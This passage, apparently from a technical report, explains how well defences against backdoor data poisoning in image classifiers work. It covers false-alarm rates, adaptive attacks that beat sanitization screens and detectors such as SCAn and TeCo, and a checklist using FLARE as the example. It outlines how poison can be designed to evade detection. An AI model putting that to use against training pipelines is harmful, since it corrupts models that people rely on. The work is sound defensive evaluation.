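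STRIP is of some use, since an image it flags is about six times as likely to be poisoned as a random one. But for half of the flagged images to be poisoned, it would have to catch the same 1,220 poisoned images while flagging only about one clean image in a thousand.

Scores that measure only how well a detector ranks images hide this problem. In the tests on *IU* at a 0.39% poison rate, IBD-PSC ranked a triggered image above a clean one 75% of the time. But its F1 score, which is close to 1 only when a detector catches most of the poison with few false alarms, was 0.05. An owner should therefore ask how many clean and poisoned images the detector flags at the planned poison rate.

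The same calculation applies to a filter that checks images at prediction time, where triggered images may be even rarer. If one image in a million contained the patch trigger, a filter with these error rates would raise about 164,000 false alarms for every triggered image it caught.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can pass all these tests and still fail against someone who has studied it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five automatic screens on simple linear classifiers. Each screen removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, for example the examples farthest from their class average or their nearest neighbours, or those that a model fitted worst. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data and wanted to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

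Earlier attacks, designed without the screens in mind, failed. Attacks designed around the screens raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The screens relied on each poisoned example looking unusual by itself. This is a reasonable assumption for accidental errors, which arise independently, but an attacker can plan all the poison together.

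The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The screens were also fully automatic, and Koh and colleagues point out that a person might notice something odd in the poisoned examples. Schneider and colleagues cite this work as evidence about detecting triggers, but it measured general errors in linear models, so it supports their point only by analogy.

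Adaptive tests have become more common since then, though Abad and colleagues found them in only about 58% of the papers they reviewed. The recent ones target several different assumptions:

- **Poison is learned faster than clean data.** *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on this assumption, which many all-to-all attacks already violate, and includes a test with an attacker who deliberately slows the learning of poison.
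- **Poisoned and clean images have separate features.** According to *TED-LaST* (2025), adaptive attacks can weaken SCAn by reducing this separation.
- **Triggered images react differently to corruption, such as blur or noise.** The same paper describes attacks that get past TeCo, a detector based on this difference.
- **A public model will disagree with the poisoned labels.** *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares the suspicious model with CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images. In one adaptive test, many poisoned images escaped detection, but these had faint triggers, and the defence caught most of the strongly triggered ones.

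The adaptive tests of the CLIP-based defence used a poison rate of 5%, about 30 times the lowest rate in the universal-backdoor experiments. A defence that passes at 5% may still miss an attack with two poisoned samples per class.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against an attack designed to make poisoned features resemble clean ones. It found 92.1% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean images. At the 10% poison rate they used on CIFAR-10, that leaves about 395 poisoned images, almost four times as many as Wang and colleagues used in a successful one-target attack. The two attacks differ, but a high detection rate doesn't guarantee safety. Hou and colleagues don't report how well the attack worked after retraining in this test.

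An owner can test some of a screen's assumptions without inventing a new attack. If the screen relies on finding a sizeable group of poisoned images in one class, the owner can spread the same number over many classes. If it relies on the attack having a single target class, they can try an all-to-all attack. For other assumptions, they can use published attacks in the isolated test, then retrain and measure how much of the attack's effect remains.

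### A checklist for a claimed defence

The table uses FLARE as an example because its published tests are unusually broad.

| Question | What to look for | FLARE's published results |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack types did the test include? | One target, several targets, correct labels and a universal backdoor | The first three, plus untargeted attacks, but no universal backdoor |
| How much poison did each class contain? | The lowest amount in the owner's plan, not just a rate for the whole dataset | At least 100 samples per class in the all-to-all tests on CIFAR-10, compared with two in a universal backdoor |
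| Did the attack work without the defence, and did the trigger fool a clean model? | Both success rates | Hou and colleagues report both |
| How much clean data did the defence discard? | A count for poisoned data and for data without poison, as Han and colleagues give for SAGE on poisoned data | With no poison, 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.89% of Tiny ImageNet |
| What happened to clean accuracy? | Accuracy after retraining, compared with a clean model | Within one point in 18 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, but only about 50% in later tests by Han and colleagues at a 1% poison rate |
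| How did the worst class do? | The highest attack success rate for any critical class, over several runs | Detection was consistently good for each of ten target classes in five attacks, but there are no success rates by class |
| Did the attacker know the defence? | A test of its main assumption, with attack success after retraining | One such attack, with detection rates only |

On this evidence, FLARE is a reasonable choice for a heavily poisoned dataset, but an owner who is worried about a universal backdoor would need to run the transfer test before relying on it.
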